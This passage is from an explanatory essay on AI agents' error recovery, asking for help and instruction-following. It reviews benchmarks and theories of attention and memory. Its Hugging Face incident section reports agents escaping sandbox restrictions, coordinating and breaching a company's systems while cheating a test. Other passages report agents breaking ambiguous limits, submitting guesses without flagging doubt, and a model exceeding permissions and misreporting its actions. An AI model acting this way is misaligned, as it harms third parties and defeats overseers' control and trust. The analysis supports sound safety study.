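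The bottleneck therefore comes from a harness that hides what came before and what comes next from the model, so it isn't evidence that models in general can't recover. It does show that two remedies conflict, because removing the history stops a model's old mistakes from influencing it but also removes the information it needs to find them.

### Noticing that a tool has failed

Researchers study how AI systems recover from tool failures by deliberately breaking a tool at a chosen moment, a method called fault injection. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used this method in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel agency and a trading platform. Six models attempted 24 tasks under five conditions, in 1,920 trials. The tool might time out, disappear, reject a call because a parameter had been renamed, or return a wrong value that looked normal. Each fault happened once,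 and after a timeout or a wrong value the tool worked normally again.

Another model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The last column of the table shows how many more steps the agent took than in a run without a fault.

| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
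| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The agents were about equally likely to notice each of the three faults that came with an error message, though these faults needed quite different remedies. They were much worse at noticing a wrong value, which requires comparing the result with what they already know. For example, an agent might have to realise that a car can't hold more fuel than its tank can. Even the 58.8% looks too favourable, since the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly.

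Only the missing tool clearly changed the final state the agents reached. Two runs without any fault reached the same final state 63.3% of the time, so the differences seen with other faults could be ordinary variation. Wrong values can still cause harm without changing the final state. For example, an agent may read a false bank balance and pass it on to a customer, which misinforms the customer but leaves the account unchanged.

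Three of the six models were reasoning versions of the other three. The reasoning versions reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Kraishan takes this as evidence that extra reasoning helps with finding alternatives more than with checking results. However, an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. This could understate how often reasoning models notice faults, because they do much of their thinking before they write a reply.

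Adding a line to the prompt that told two of the models to check every result made no significant difference to how often they noticed faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly finds that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable. Checking helps only if the agent has something to check against, such as a second source or a known limit. The models Kraishan tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were small or old when the study appeared in October 2026, so stronger models may notice more faults.

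### Blaming the wrong cause

An agent can notice a problem and still misunderstand its cause. In 2025, AI Village had several agents run competing online shops. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly clicked in the wrong place and blamed software bugs when the page didn't respond as expected.

Gemini correctly detected that something had gone wrong, but its explanation, a broken button, pointed to remedies that couldn't work. Waiting for a repair, reporting the fault or looking for another route doesn't make clicks more accurate. Further misclicks can also seem to confirm the explanation, because each one looks like another bug. Gemini could have tested it by comparing where it clicked with where the button was. A mismatch would have shown that the problem was the click rather than the software.

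Newer agents still have trouble diagnosing problems, at least when their environment changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents carry out by typing commands and identified the assumptions that a successful attempt relied on. They then changed the environment so that one assumption no longer held but the task was still possible. Agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but didn't work out the cause or revise their strategy.

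That resembles Gemini's failure in that the agents had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or none. But it doesn't show that the newest models still blame software for their own misclicks. Models have become much better at operating a screen since 2025, so they misclick less, but the number of tasks they complete doesn't show whether they would now explain their misclicks correctly.

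Agents do better when the environment provides more of the diagnosis. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment on ToolMaze, a set of tasks with failing tools, in which the tool's reply described the fault and listed other tools that could help. Success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, so most attempts still failed. Better diagnosis can't explain all of the improvement, because the reply also included possible remedies.

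Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, also looked for ways to improve the environment. They examined 142 failed attempts by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 at jobs such as changing flights, managing files and updating medical records, and found where each one first went wrong. For each model, 27% to 30% of failures began when the agent didn't gather the information it needed. Some agents were mistaken about where they were, as when someone deletes files without realising they are in a different folder.

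Song and colleagues then changed the environments without changing the models. The new versions explicitly reported what each action had changed and took over calculations and rule checks that agents tended to get wrong. On tasks set aside for testing, success rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average. The researchers didn't count mistakes that an agent corrected without affecting the outcome, so their data can show where an unrepaired failure began, but not what share of errors the models repaired.

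### Waiting, retrying or giving up

An agent that knows the cause of a failure may still choose the wrong remedy. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents a job in GitLab, an application for managing software projects. They had to read some files, create one issue (an entry describing a problem), write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the exact wording for the issue and the report, so the agents mainly had to follow the procedure while tools failed.

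In the main experiment, an agent that tried to finish too early received either a neutral message inviting it to take another turn or a list of unfinished steps with advice. The advice made GPT-4o mini perform worse. It completed the whole job in 124 of 216 runs with the advice, compared with 142 with the neutral message. In 20 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the advice. All 20 involved a rate limit that blocked requests for one or five seconds. In those 20 failures, the agent still had its tools but stopped using them and reported that it couldn't finish.

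The advice included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." This may have led the agents to treat a brief delay as a permanent obstacle, though other parts of the message could also have caused that mistake. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar problem in a separate experiment. The advice was associated with 17 losses and no wins, all during bursts of server errors.

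In later experiments with a revised recovery policy, the latest models had very little trouble. Of the 96 runs in each condition, 84 could be completed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 84, whether it received advice, a neutral message or neither. GPT-6.1 Sol also completed all of those runs whose outcome is known. GPT-4o mini left the project in the correct state in 67 runs without a message, 72 with a neutral message and 82 with advice and details of what had already happened.

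This is the best evidence here that recent models can recover from ordinary tool failures, but the tasks were small and similar to one another. The harness also handled some of the recovery, for example by preventing the agent from creating the same issue twice, and Gupta didn't run the experiment without that protection. In the refund example, a harness that blocked duplicate payments would make a careless retry harmless, so the agent would look better at recovery than it was.

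Another limitation is that researchers usually decide for themselves which faults to test. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) instead based its mix of faults on incidents reported in 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects. It concludes that a larger model doesn't make an agent more fault-tolerant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the good results for Claude and Sol, because they differ from GPT-4o mini in training as well as size.

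### Undoing the damage

Some mistakes cause damage that needs to be undone. An agent sorting a folder, for example, may put every file in the right place but overwrite one that the user wanted to keep. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can restore an earlier state, using computer tasks that each agent had already completed successfully. The researchers replayed the agent's actions up to some point, introduced one or five wrong actions, and gave the agent up to ten steps to recover. They then replayed the rest of the original actions. A recovery counted as successful if the screen matched the earlier state and the replayed actions still produced the right result.

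This procedure can reveal damage that a screenshot would miss, such as a change to a hidden settings file. It showed that agents rarely restored the earlier state when they simply continued with the task. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically to use computers, restored it less than 1% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better but were still limited.

When the researchers asked the agents to return to an earlier state and showed them that state, the success rate rose by an average of 17.9 percentage points. The gains were largest for general models, including Claude and GPT-5.4, so these models had some ability to undo their mistakes but seldom used it unprompted. EvoCUA gained much less. Bang and colleagues suggest that training it mostly on successful attempts that only moved forward may have weakened its ability to go back.

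The test requires an agent to restore the state before its mistake, which is usually more than recovery needs. An agent that made a heading the wrong colour might just choose the right one and finish the task correctly without restoring the earlier state. The low scores therefore don't mean that agents fail to recover in 99% of cases.

Restoring earlier states also did little for the agents' overall success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70.3% of tasks without a recovery procedure and 71.8% with one, a difference that could easily be chance over two runs. EvoCUA fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, also within normal variation. An agent can also fail to restore a state and continue without detecting the failure. One agent scrolled to find a font as if the font menu were still open, although a terminal window now covered the screen.

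### Picking up where the work stopped

After a repair, an agent still has to resume from the right place. *ContinuityBench* interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash partway through tasks and had them continue from the current state of the environment. Average success fell from 41.7% without an interruption to 28.0% with one. When they resumed, the agents received either no record of the earlier work, a structured summary, or a summary with the full history of actions. Agents given only the summary did better than those also given the full history in 11 of 18 comparisons.

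In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, which builds software for agents, tested whether agents could complete tasks that another model had already failed. Letta first had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks in a computer terminal and kept the failed attempts. Other models then took over, with the altered files and the record of what GPT-4o mini had done. They completed an average of 11.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark, where they started clean.

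The drop probably overstates how much the earlier failed attempts hurt performance. Letta kept only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, which would have been somewhat harder than the full set even from a clean start. The ranking of models also changed. GPT-5 came first at recovery despite scoring only 20.2% on the original benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4, which led the original with 34.8%, came third. These are all models from 2025, and the test measures how well a model takes over another's failed work, which may differ from how well it repairs its own.

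The agents did best when they inherited only the altered files, worse when they also received a summary of the failed attempt, and worst with its full history. In *ContinuityBench*, the work had stopped partway rather than failed, so its record was less likely to be full of mistakes. A summary can save an agent from reading a long history, but a summary of a failed attempt may pass on the misunderstanding that caused the failure.

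Models recover from errors much better when they have a reliable account of the current state. In an experiment with planning problems, *REPOT* (2026) reports that models repaired 80.7% of deliberately inserted errors when they received the last state that a program had verified, but only 20.7% when they received just the error message. The refund agent needs a similarly reliable record, such as the payment company's list of completed refunds, to resume in the right place. Without any record, it might start again and pay 119 people twice. If it relied on its own notes, they might wrongly list customer 120 as unpaid.

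## Knowing when to stop, ask or report failure

The agent refunding 200 customers could finish its job once it knew which refunds had gone through. Sometimes an agent has no way to finish, or the only way is forbidden. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room for 12 people on Tuesday for at most £200, and the first venue's website shows no suitable room. The agent could reasonably try again later, in case someone cancels; try another way, such as a different venue; ask whether Wednesday would do; or report that no room meets all the conditions.

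Each option has a matching error. An agent that reloads the same page all afternoon is repeating a failed action, and one that gives up after a single venue is stopping early. Booking a room for £300 exceeds what the user permitted. Booking a room for eight and reporting the job as done is a false claim of completion. Trying again is useful when something such as new information, a different method or the passage of time could change the outcome, and the next attempt is still within the limits.

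Whether an agent should ask the user depends partly on how much a wrong guess could lose. If the agent is 80% sure that Wednesday would suit the user, and a wrong booking wastes £200, guessing loses £40 on average. Asking is better if the user would rather be interrupted than lose £40. This calculation doesn't apply to limits, because being 80% sure that the user would approve £300 doesn't give the agent permission to spend it.

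### Asking about gaps in the instructions

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for help when they need it. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and built three to five gaps into each. One task was to find the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the instructions didn't define "quick". Other gaps were ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing.

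The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague was a language model that supplied a missing detail if asked about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
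| *Database queries* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| *Software engineering* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The fall in solved tasks understates how well the models asked for missing information, because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it will resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it will do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39% on database queries. The share of gaps resolved is therefore a better measure of asking. By that measure, Claude and Gemini were moderately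 good at asking about database queries, while the two GPT models missed about three quarters or more of the gaps in both fields.

The simulated colleague may also have been less helpful than a real one, who would usually try to answer a vague question or ask what the agent meant. A sensible guess was almost never good enough in these tasks, though it often is in ordinary work. All four models date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since released newer ones.

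### Unclear goals and unclear limits

A later test, *AM-Bench*, covers some newer models and separates gaps in the goal from gaps in the rules. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses.

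Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed the task. To allow for this, the researchers gave each run that contained a question the same system's average result on the complete version. The last column shows the resulting estimate.

| Instructions | Finished the work | Kept to the limits | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
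|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero in the last row is partly due to the design, which required agents to obey rules they had not been told. Ambiguous limits are a fairer test. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material but described tools for reading people's profiles as a resource for the job. A careful assistant might have asked whether the profiles were allowed. With ambiguous limits, agents finished the work almost as often as with complete instructions, but broke a rule in more than half their runs.

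Agents also asked less often about limits than about goals. Answers can help only in runs where the agent asked, so the estimates imply that agents asked in at least 24% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only about 5% to 10% when the limits were missing. This is understandable, because an agent needs a goal to start but can carry on without knowing the limits. As a result, an agent can look reliable to someone who checks only whether it finished the work.

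How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. All four used the same models, so at least some of the models could ask more often than they usually did.

### Repeating, giving up and claiming success

o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4 did. Models still sometimes stop too early. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave up during brief server errors after being advised to report blocked steps.

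An agent can also submit an answer after noting in its reasoning that it is stuck. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts in their test. In 45% of the failures classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 had explicitly noted in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer. This figure covers only one class of failures, so the rate across all of Claude's attempts would be lower.

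Submitting a guess isn't necessarily dishonest. In a test that gives no credit for an empty answer, a guess can't lower the score. But a user who receives the guess without any mention of the doubts will probably assume the work is finished. Claude was also the only model in the study that explicitly reported a task as infeasible, so the other models weren't necessarily more honest. The two GPT models mostly failed because they worked from a false assumption and didn't detect that anything was missing.

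To measure how agents handle impossible tasks, researchers need tasks that are certainly impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes one approach, which is to run several agents on a task, find the tools that every successful run used, and remove them. This needs few resources and works for many kinds of task, but an agent might still find a way to complete the task without those tools. If such a way exists, an honest report of failure is mistaken, even if the test counts it as correct.

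### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions.

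Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

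Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that this was true of 30% to 40% of the programs in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The figures strongly suggest that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, though a task that no model has solved may still be possible.

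The agents could have reported that their tasks were impossible, but they looked for ways to get a passing score instead. They soon found a shortcut to the hidden text. However, their instructions said that they would fail if they used any weakness except the specified one, and they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would check. According to OpenAI, many agents therefore kept working for days after they had the right answer, without improving their scores. This was as fruitless as an early agent repeating one failed command, even though these agents tried many methods and divided the work among themselves.

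The transcripts suggest that the models did consider their work cheating, although Fortune (2026) reported in July that they might not have. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope and then carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

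These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators caught it making errors in its analysis. The quotations are more reliable than the counts because people could check them directly.

### A model that was too persistent to release

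According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done.

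The model had improved in one respect, showing less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness". This includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

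Jain's comment suggests that training against one of the two faults can make the other worse. But the press accounts don't give rates for either fault, and evidence from a single model can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint about mission creep in GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI hadn't solved the problem by November.

### Missing ability or rewarded behaviour?

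Both cases count against the claim that AI agents give up easily or can't work round obstacles. The Hugging Face attack took several days, and the agents recovered from many setbacks. The attack shows that some agents can be this persistent, but not that most are, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and some had unusually large budgets.

The cases also give some support to a different criticism, that agents put a task's goal above its limits. The agents at Hugging Face knew the limits and crossed them. When the limits were ambiguous, the agents in *AM-Bench* usually finished the work but often broke the limits. However, it is hard to say what goal the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing. Their assigned task was to use a particular weakness, and an agent pursuing that goal would have had to stop once it concluded that this was impossible. Most of the agents were pursuing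 a passing score instead. Some abandoned even that goal and ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents.

An alternative explanation is that the agents had the necessary ability but did what training had rewarded. Suppose a grader gives one point for a pass and nothing for a failure or an honest report that the task is impossible. An agent with a 1% chance of passing by a dubious method will score higher on average by trying it than by reporting the problem. Reinforcement learning with such a grader would teach a model to keep trying instead of reporting the problem.

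OpenAI gives some evidence for this explanation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to cheat by probing the test's infrastructure became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the incident. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. The model can therefore probably stay within limits, although some of the drop may have come from the harness blocking actions that the model still attempted.

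How much training contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI was explaining the behaviour of its own model and the outside investigators didn't examine its training. Even if training was the cause, the agents may still have had a problem with inhibition. Practice also explains why people slip on the Stroop test, and psychologists still call that a failure of inhibition. An agent that has learned to cheat, writes that cheating isn't allowed and then cheats has failed in a similar way. Researchers could separate the explanations by telling agents, truthfully, that accurately reporting an impossible task earns as much as a pass. Agents that then stopped would have been following the reward, while any that still carried on would seem unable to hold back.

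Rewards explain less well why agents fail to ask for help. They could teach an agent not to ask for information it knows it needs, but the GPT models in *HiL-Bench* mostly didn't notice that they needed any. Training may be able to change even this. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, with rewards for relevant questions and small penalties for irrelevant ones. It then resolved more of the gaps in new tasks and asked fewer irrelevant questions. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than which details database queries tend to leave out.

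## Competing explanations of the weaknesses

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' emails and tells it never to promise a delivery date. On the third day, the agent promises one. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The instruction was still in the context, but the customer's pleading outweighed it.
- The instruction had dropped out of the context, and the agent had no other record of it.
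- The agent's training had rewarded pleasing customers, and had seldom rewarded keeping to a rule that displeased them.
- The agent slips once in a thousand emails, and by the third day it had answered a thousand.
- The agent misread the order page and thought it was only repeating a date that the company had confirmed.

People have used all five kinds of explanation for the weaknesses of AI agents, and the right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. For example, repeating the instruction every morning would help if the agent had lost it, but not if the agent had misread the page.

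### Can attention enforce an instruction?

Patel and colleagues attribute the failures they found on long Stroop lists to the transformer architecture. They first made this argument in a March 2025 preprint, months before OpenAI released GPT-5. In the abstract of the published paper, which Neuroscience News reprints, they add that the models failed to increase their control as interference rose.

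Patel told Dolan that human attention has three systems, alerting, orienting and executive control. Roughly, these keep a person ready, select what to attend to, and resolve conflicts. In his view, executive control can block a habitual response from the outset, which makes an instruction a hard constraint. Self-attention can only give the habit less weight, which makes the instruction a soft constraint, so the habit may still prevail when there is enough interference.

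Rob Dearborn gave a similar diagnosis in December 2025, arguing that everything competes in one channel. The company's rule, the customer's email, tool output and the agent's own notes all reach the model as tokens in the same context. Developers mark which text comes from the company and which from the customer, but the marks are also tokens, and the model has to learn to respect them.

*What LLMs lack*, a forum post, describes the gap as an inability to ignore irrelevant information completely or to treat any principle as absolute. It suggests this is why people can still talk models into breaking their rules. One reader replied that models' cognitive control has been improving, so the gap may not be a difference in kind.

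The argument from architecture depends on how self-attention turns relevance scores into weights. It uses a function called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If an instruction has score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the instruction's weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

Suppose the instruction is a single token with a score of 5, and 100 other tokens each score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, the instruction's weight is 148/248, or 60%. With 10,000 other tokens, its weight falls to 148/10,148, or 1.5%, even though its score is still 5. The table also shows the instruction's weight when it scores 10, and when another token, such as a contradictory request, scores 10 as well.

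| Other tokens, each scoring 0 | Weight if the instruction scores 5 | Weight if it scores 10 | Weight if it and one rival both score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 41% |

A trained model doesn't have to lose track of an instruction in this way, because training determines the scores. Raising the instruction's score by 2.3 offsets a tenfold increase in irrelevant text. Competing text is harder to deal with, because if training raises its score together with the instruction's, the instruction's weight can't exceed 50%. The model therefore has to learn to score the two differently.

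*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that concentrating on the few relevant tokens becomes progressively harder as a text gets longer, because the average attention weight per token falls in inverse proportion to the text's length. The average has to fall because the weights add up to one, but this doesn't determine the weight of any particular token. Weight also isn't the same as influence, since an instruction with a weight of 1.5% can still decide the answer if the tokens that share the other 98.5% have no bearing on it.

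### Length or competition?

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether long texts or competing statements harm a model's recall more. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code after reading the text. Liu filled the rest of the text with either neutral material, such as random words, or more sentences about secret codes. The five models tested were small, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

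Neutral material hardly reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Liu tested most fully, still answered correctly at least 96% of the time in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When sentences about codes took the place of the neutral material, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% in texts of 8,000 tokens or more. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, where Liu could separate the effects, the loss of accuracy came almost entirely from sentences that gave the river a different code, and hardly at all from codes for other things.

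Liu also measured how much attention the model gave to the right sentence. Attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the model's confidence in the right code fell, while text length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, confidence barely fell until attention to the sentence dropped to about 35%, then fell steeply. So competition for attention seems to matter much more than length in this task.

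However, the test is weak evidence that the models lacked control, because nothing in the text showed which code was right. A person who read two different codes for the river would also have to guess, and would be right half the time. Across the five models, accuracy in texts with at least one rival was between 25% and 52%. The email agent is in a better position, since it can tell the company's rule from the customer's request. A fairer test would include a reason to trust one sentence over the others. Liu also observed attention without changing it, so low attention may accompany errors without causing them.

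Other work gives dilution a larger role. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the main cause of worse retrieval in contexts of around a million tokens, though simple modifications substantially reduced the dilution. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) found that accuracy and attention to the target both fell sharply as the context grew, even when the model could reason first. Briefly training the model on the text in its context increased its attention to the target and improved accuracy. These findings may be compatible with Liu's, because a larger collection of real documents usually contains more passages that resemble the right one.

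Training can also change how a model distributes its attention. *FocuSFT* (2026) compared two ways of training the same model, measuring its attention on a 4,096-token record of an agent's work. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, and most of the rest went to the first few tokens, which often absorb attention without carrying useful information. After training designed to counter dilution, the model gave the content 41.4%. The same architecture can therefore give very different amounts of attention to the same material, depending on training.

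### Does a prompt fade inside the model?

Researchers can also measure how long a prompt keeps affecting a model's internal activity. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two prompts that differed by as little as one word, followed each with the same passage, and compared the internal activity. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompts.

The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. When α is 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to a quarter. The difference between two unrelated prompts started larger than the difference between two that varied by a word, but it shrank at about the same rate.

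In untrained networks of the same design, α was only about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made prompts fade faster. This suggests that the architecture alone doesn't determine the rate. Xiang proves that, under certain conditions, the trace must eventually shrink almost in proportion to 1/t. But the proof gives a useful limit only when the text is well over e^Δ times as long as the prompt, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In a trained model with 160 million parameters, the gap was typically 17 or 18 in some early layers. Since e¹⁷ is about 24 million, the proof gives no useful limit for any text that such a model can read.

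Xiang connects the fading with agents that drift from instructions given once at the start. But the prompts in these measurements were short scenes and ordinary sentences, followed by unrelated passages. Remembering an unrelated opening sentence does little to help a model predict the next word of an encyclopedia article. Training may have taught the models to drop irrelevant material, in which case an instruction that stays relevant might fade more slowly. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

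The experiment measures how much of a prompt remains, not how a model represents a goal. It does provide some evidence that attention affects how often models follow instructions, because slightly raising an instruction's attention scores made models follow it more often, though they also tended to repeat it back. A goal can also survive outside the fading trace of the prompt. For instance, the language of a prompt remained detectable in the text that models went on to write. Similarly, an agent that keeps writing about its task keeps the task in its recent context.

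### What a separate controller would add

Patel's explanation implies that a model with a dedicated control mechanism would do better. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a mechanism can work in simulated agents, each with two small neural networks. One network learned a simple default response, and the other could override it.

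In a version of the Stroop task, the agents practised reading words more often than naming colours. The default network learned to respond only to the word, and the control network overrode it when the instruction called for the colour. In a navigation task with two possible destinations, removing the control network made the agent go to the more familiar destination whatever the instruction. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in control, sometimes make the same mistake.

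This supports the idea that separating control from habit is useful. But the two networks had the same design and received the same information. They behaved differently because the researchers trained one to be as simple as possible and the other to earn rewards. The experiment therefore also shows that an ordinary network can learn to follow an instruction that conflicts with a habit. It didn't involve transformers or long lists, so it doesn't show whether a language model needs a separate controller.

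The Stroop study can't settle this either, because all its models were transformers. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train two designs on the same data and test both. Some evidence already counts against a strict architectural limit. Letting models reason before answering greatly improved their accuracy on conflicting strings of letters, without changing their architecture. Patel doesn't count gains from written reasoning, but he concedes that more training data would probably make models reliable on longer lists.

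A soft constraint can also be strong enough in practice. For example, when Wang gave familiar words temporary meanings, one model strongly preferred the correct word despite interference from the old meaning. Human control isn't absolute either, since people make some errors on mismatched Stroop trials.

### No lasting record of events

A model's weights normally stop changing when training ends. What happens to the email agent on Monday doesn't change its weights, so on Wednesday it can recall Monday's events only from its context and any files the harness has kept. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that this lack of lasting memory is the main thing separating language models from human-level intelligence.

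Park distinguishes two forms of human memory. Explicit memory holds facts and events, depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain, and can store something after one exposure. Implicit memory holds skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle, and builds up through repetition. Park considers language models much closer to implicit memory, because they learn gradually by correcting errors and spread what they learn over many connections. Once trained, they respond automatically to their context. People rely heavily on explicit memory to plan and make decisions, so Park concludes that a system with only implicit memory can't match them.

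To support the link to executive function, Park cites research in which memory of the past helped people plan and remember what they intended to do. In another study, people with Down syndrome who did poorly on tests of explicit memory also had weaker working memory and flexibility. Down syndrome affects many abilities at once, so this correlation is weak evidence that poor memory caused the other difficulties.

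Park argues that models reason well and can plan within the context window, which Park compares to human working memory. Park expects them to struggle with work that outgrows the window, such as a 1,000-page book or a year-long project split into daily tasks. Park also suggests that models show little inhibition or task-switching because they don't need these abilities without a memory of events. This last claim is hard to accept, because a Stroop list requires inhibition within a single prompt, and an agent with six problems and one budget has to decide when to switch.

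Limited working memory may be another cause. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) proposes that the models' architecture limits it, as an explanation for why they do much worse on the N-back task as N increases. In this task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. However, language models can repeat 50 digits in order, so they can hold the items, but they seem to have more trouble tracking which one matters at each step.

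If a missing record were the main cause, agents would stay on task while everything fitted in the context window and lose track once it didn't. Project Vend partly fits this, since Claude abolished discount codes and was offering them again within days. But the breakdowns in Vending-Bench had no clear relation to when the context window filled up, and web agents lost track of their objective even when the relevant information was still in the window. An agent therefore has to use its record as well as keep one.

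An AI system's records can also preserve its mistakes. In Second Thoughts, Newman took the factual errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of its online shop as a sign that the model couldn't keep track of information over a long project. But Gemini had blamed the software for its own misclicks when they happened, so it could have remembered everything it wrote down and still given a false account.

Park's theory is difficult to test. A model's failure supports the theory, but a success may only mean that developers added similar problems to the training data. Park therefore proposes teaching a model addition and the definition of multiplication, but deliberately leaving multiplication problems out of its training data. If the model could still solve one, that would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Another test would have a model track a rapidly changing situation over a long period without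 writing it down.

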